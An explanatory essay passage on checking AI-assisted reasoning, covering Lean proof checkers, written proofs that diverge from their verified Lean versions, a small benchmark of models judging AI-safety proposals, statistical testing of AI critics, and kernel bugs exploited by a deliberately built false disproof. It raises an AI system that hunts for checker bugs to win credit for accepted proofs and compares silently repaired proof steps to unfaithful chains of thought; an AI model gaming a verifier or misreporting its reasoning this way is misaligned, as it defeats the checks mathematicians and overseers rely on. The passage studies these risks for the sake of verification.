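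The difficulty of following long reasoning returns here, because a reader has to understand how thousands of lines of definitions depend on one another. According to Xena, the best evidence that the classification statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no definition left a group off the list, since the statement would then be false and the proof would have failed. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than it should be, and the proof could still succeed.

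Readers can also misunderstand which claim a tool has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that had code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Even when the Lean code proves the right theorem, the written proof may contain errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to its Lean version. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the checker accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a bad step. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who learns the argument from the written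 proof may learn a step that does not work.

This resembles the problem of unfaithful chains of thought. In mathematics, however, the checked code is available, so a reader who doubts a step in the paper can compare it with the code.

### Judgements without a formal standard

A bank could use the same approach for part of its loan decisions. The bank's lending rules are precise, so a program can take the applicant's figures and confirm that the policy rules out the loan. If the bank had recorded the new figure, the program would never use the old one by mistake. But the program can't check whether the file lists every debt or whether the policy is sensible. No set of rules settles those questions step by step.

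Much of what people want to know about AI is of this second kind. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge research proposals about AI safety. The models had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that the newer models are worse judges, but it gives no sign that they are better, even though models that year produced proofs that had eluded mathematicians for more than a century.

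The difference makes sense given how people check the two kinds of work. A proof either passes the checker or fails, so a model can try an approach, get immediate feedback, and try another if it fails. For a research proposal, the closest thing to a right answer is an expert's opinion, and the estimate of 77% implies that people would disagree with the label on almost a quarter of the pairs. A reviewer who matched that estimate would become less accurate by just following the best model, even if doing so saved a lot of reading.

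Critics can still be useful where formal proof is impossible, even if they score poorly on research proposals. A model may be poor at ranking two proposals but good at noticing that one of them cites a result incorrectly. A person can check that claim by looking up the citation, but has no similar way to check an overall preference. Critics are therefore likely to be most useful when they point to something specific that a person can confirm.

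### Testing a tool instead of following it

People who use a tool to check reasoning they can't check themselves have to check the tool, and they may need another tool for that. This objection applies to every tool in this section, but it isn't decisive, because people can test a tool on cases where they already know the answer instead of following everything it does.

Testing a critic puts very little load on working memory. An evaluator can give it traces with known errors, compare each verdict with the right answer, and keep a tally. The work grows with how reliable the critic needs to be, but not with the length of the reasoning it will later check. A critic that caught all the errors in 130 test cases could still miss up to about 2% of errors in general, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

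The test cases also have to resemble the real ones, and somebody has to know the right answers. Performance on planted errors that reviewers chose for their clarity is weak evidence of performance on subtle ones. For research proposals, the answers used as correct are opinions.

Tests are weakest when someone is deliberately looking for a case the tool gets wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the proof triggered unrelated bugs in the two programs. The official checker never inspected one expression, and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted it.

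If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. The calculation fails when somebody deliberately builds a proof to exploit bugs in both checkers. An AI system that gets credit whenever a checker accepts its proof might look for such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, considers the danger theoretical so far. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

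Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a system's own checker had accepted, and he compared the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more bugs in Lean's official checker, and that the independent checker nanoda caught every one. This shows that a second checker can stop false proofs that the first would accept. Paulson's observation may still be literally true, because the bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a false proof that somebody believed.

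Lean's developers have since gone beyond testing. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that any set of statements it accepts is free of contradictions, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not bugs in the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

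This narrows the regress but doesn't quite end it. Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that checker could in principle have let a bad proof through. People also have to trust set theory, the computers and the statement of what con-leche guarantees. But these assumptions stay the same whether a proof has a hundred lines or 17 million, and each new proof people run through the checkers is another chance to discover a problem.

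The people who check a proof can also depend on the same tools as the people who wrote it. Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to run their checks. If Claude consistently missed some kind of error, that could have affected all of this work. Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks, and dozens of people compiled the original code and got the same exported proof. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted that proof.
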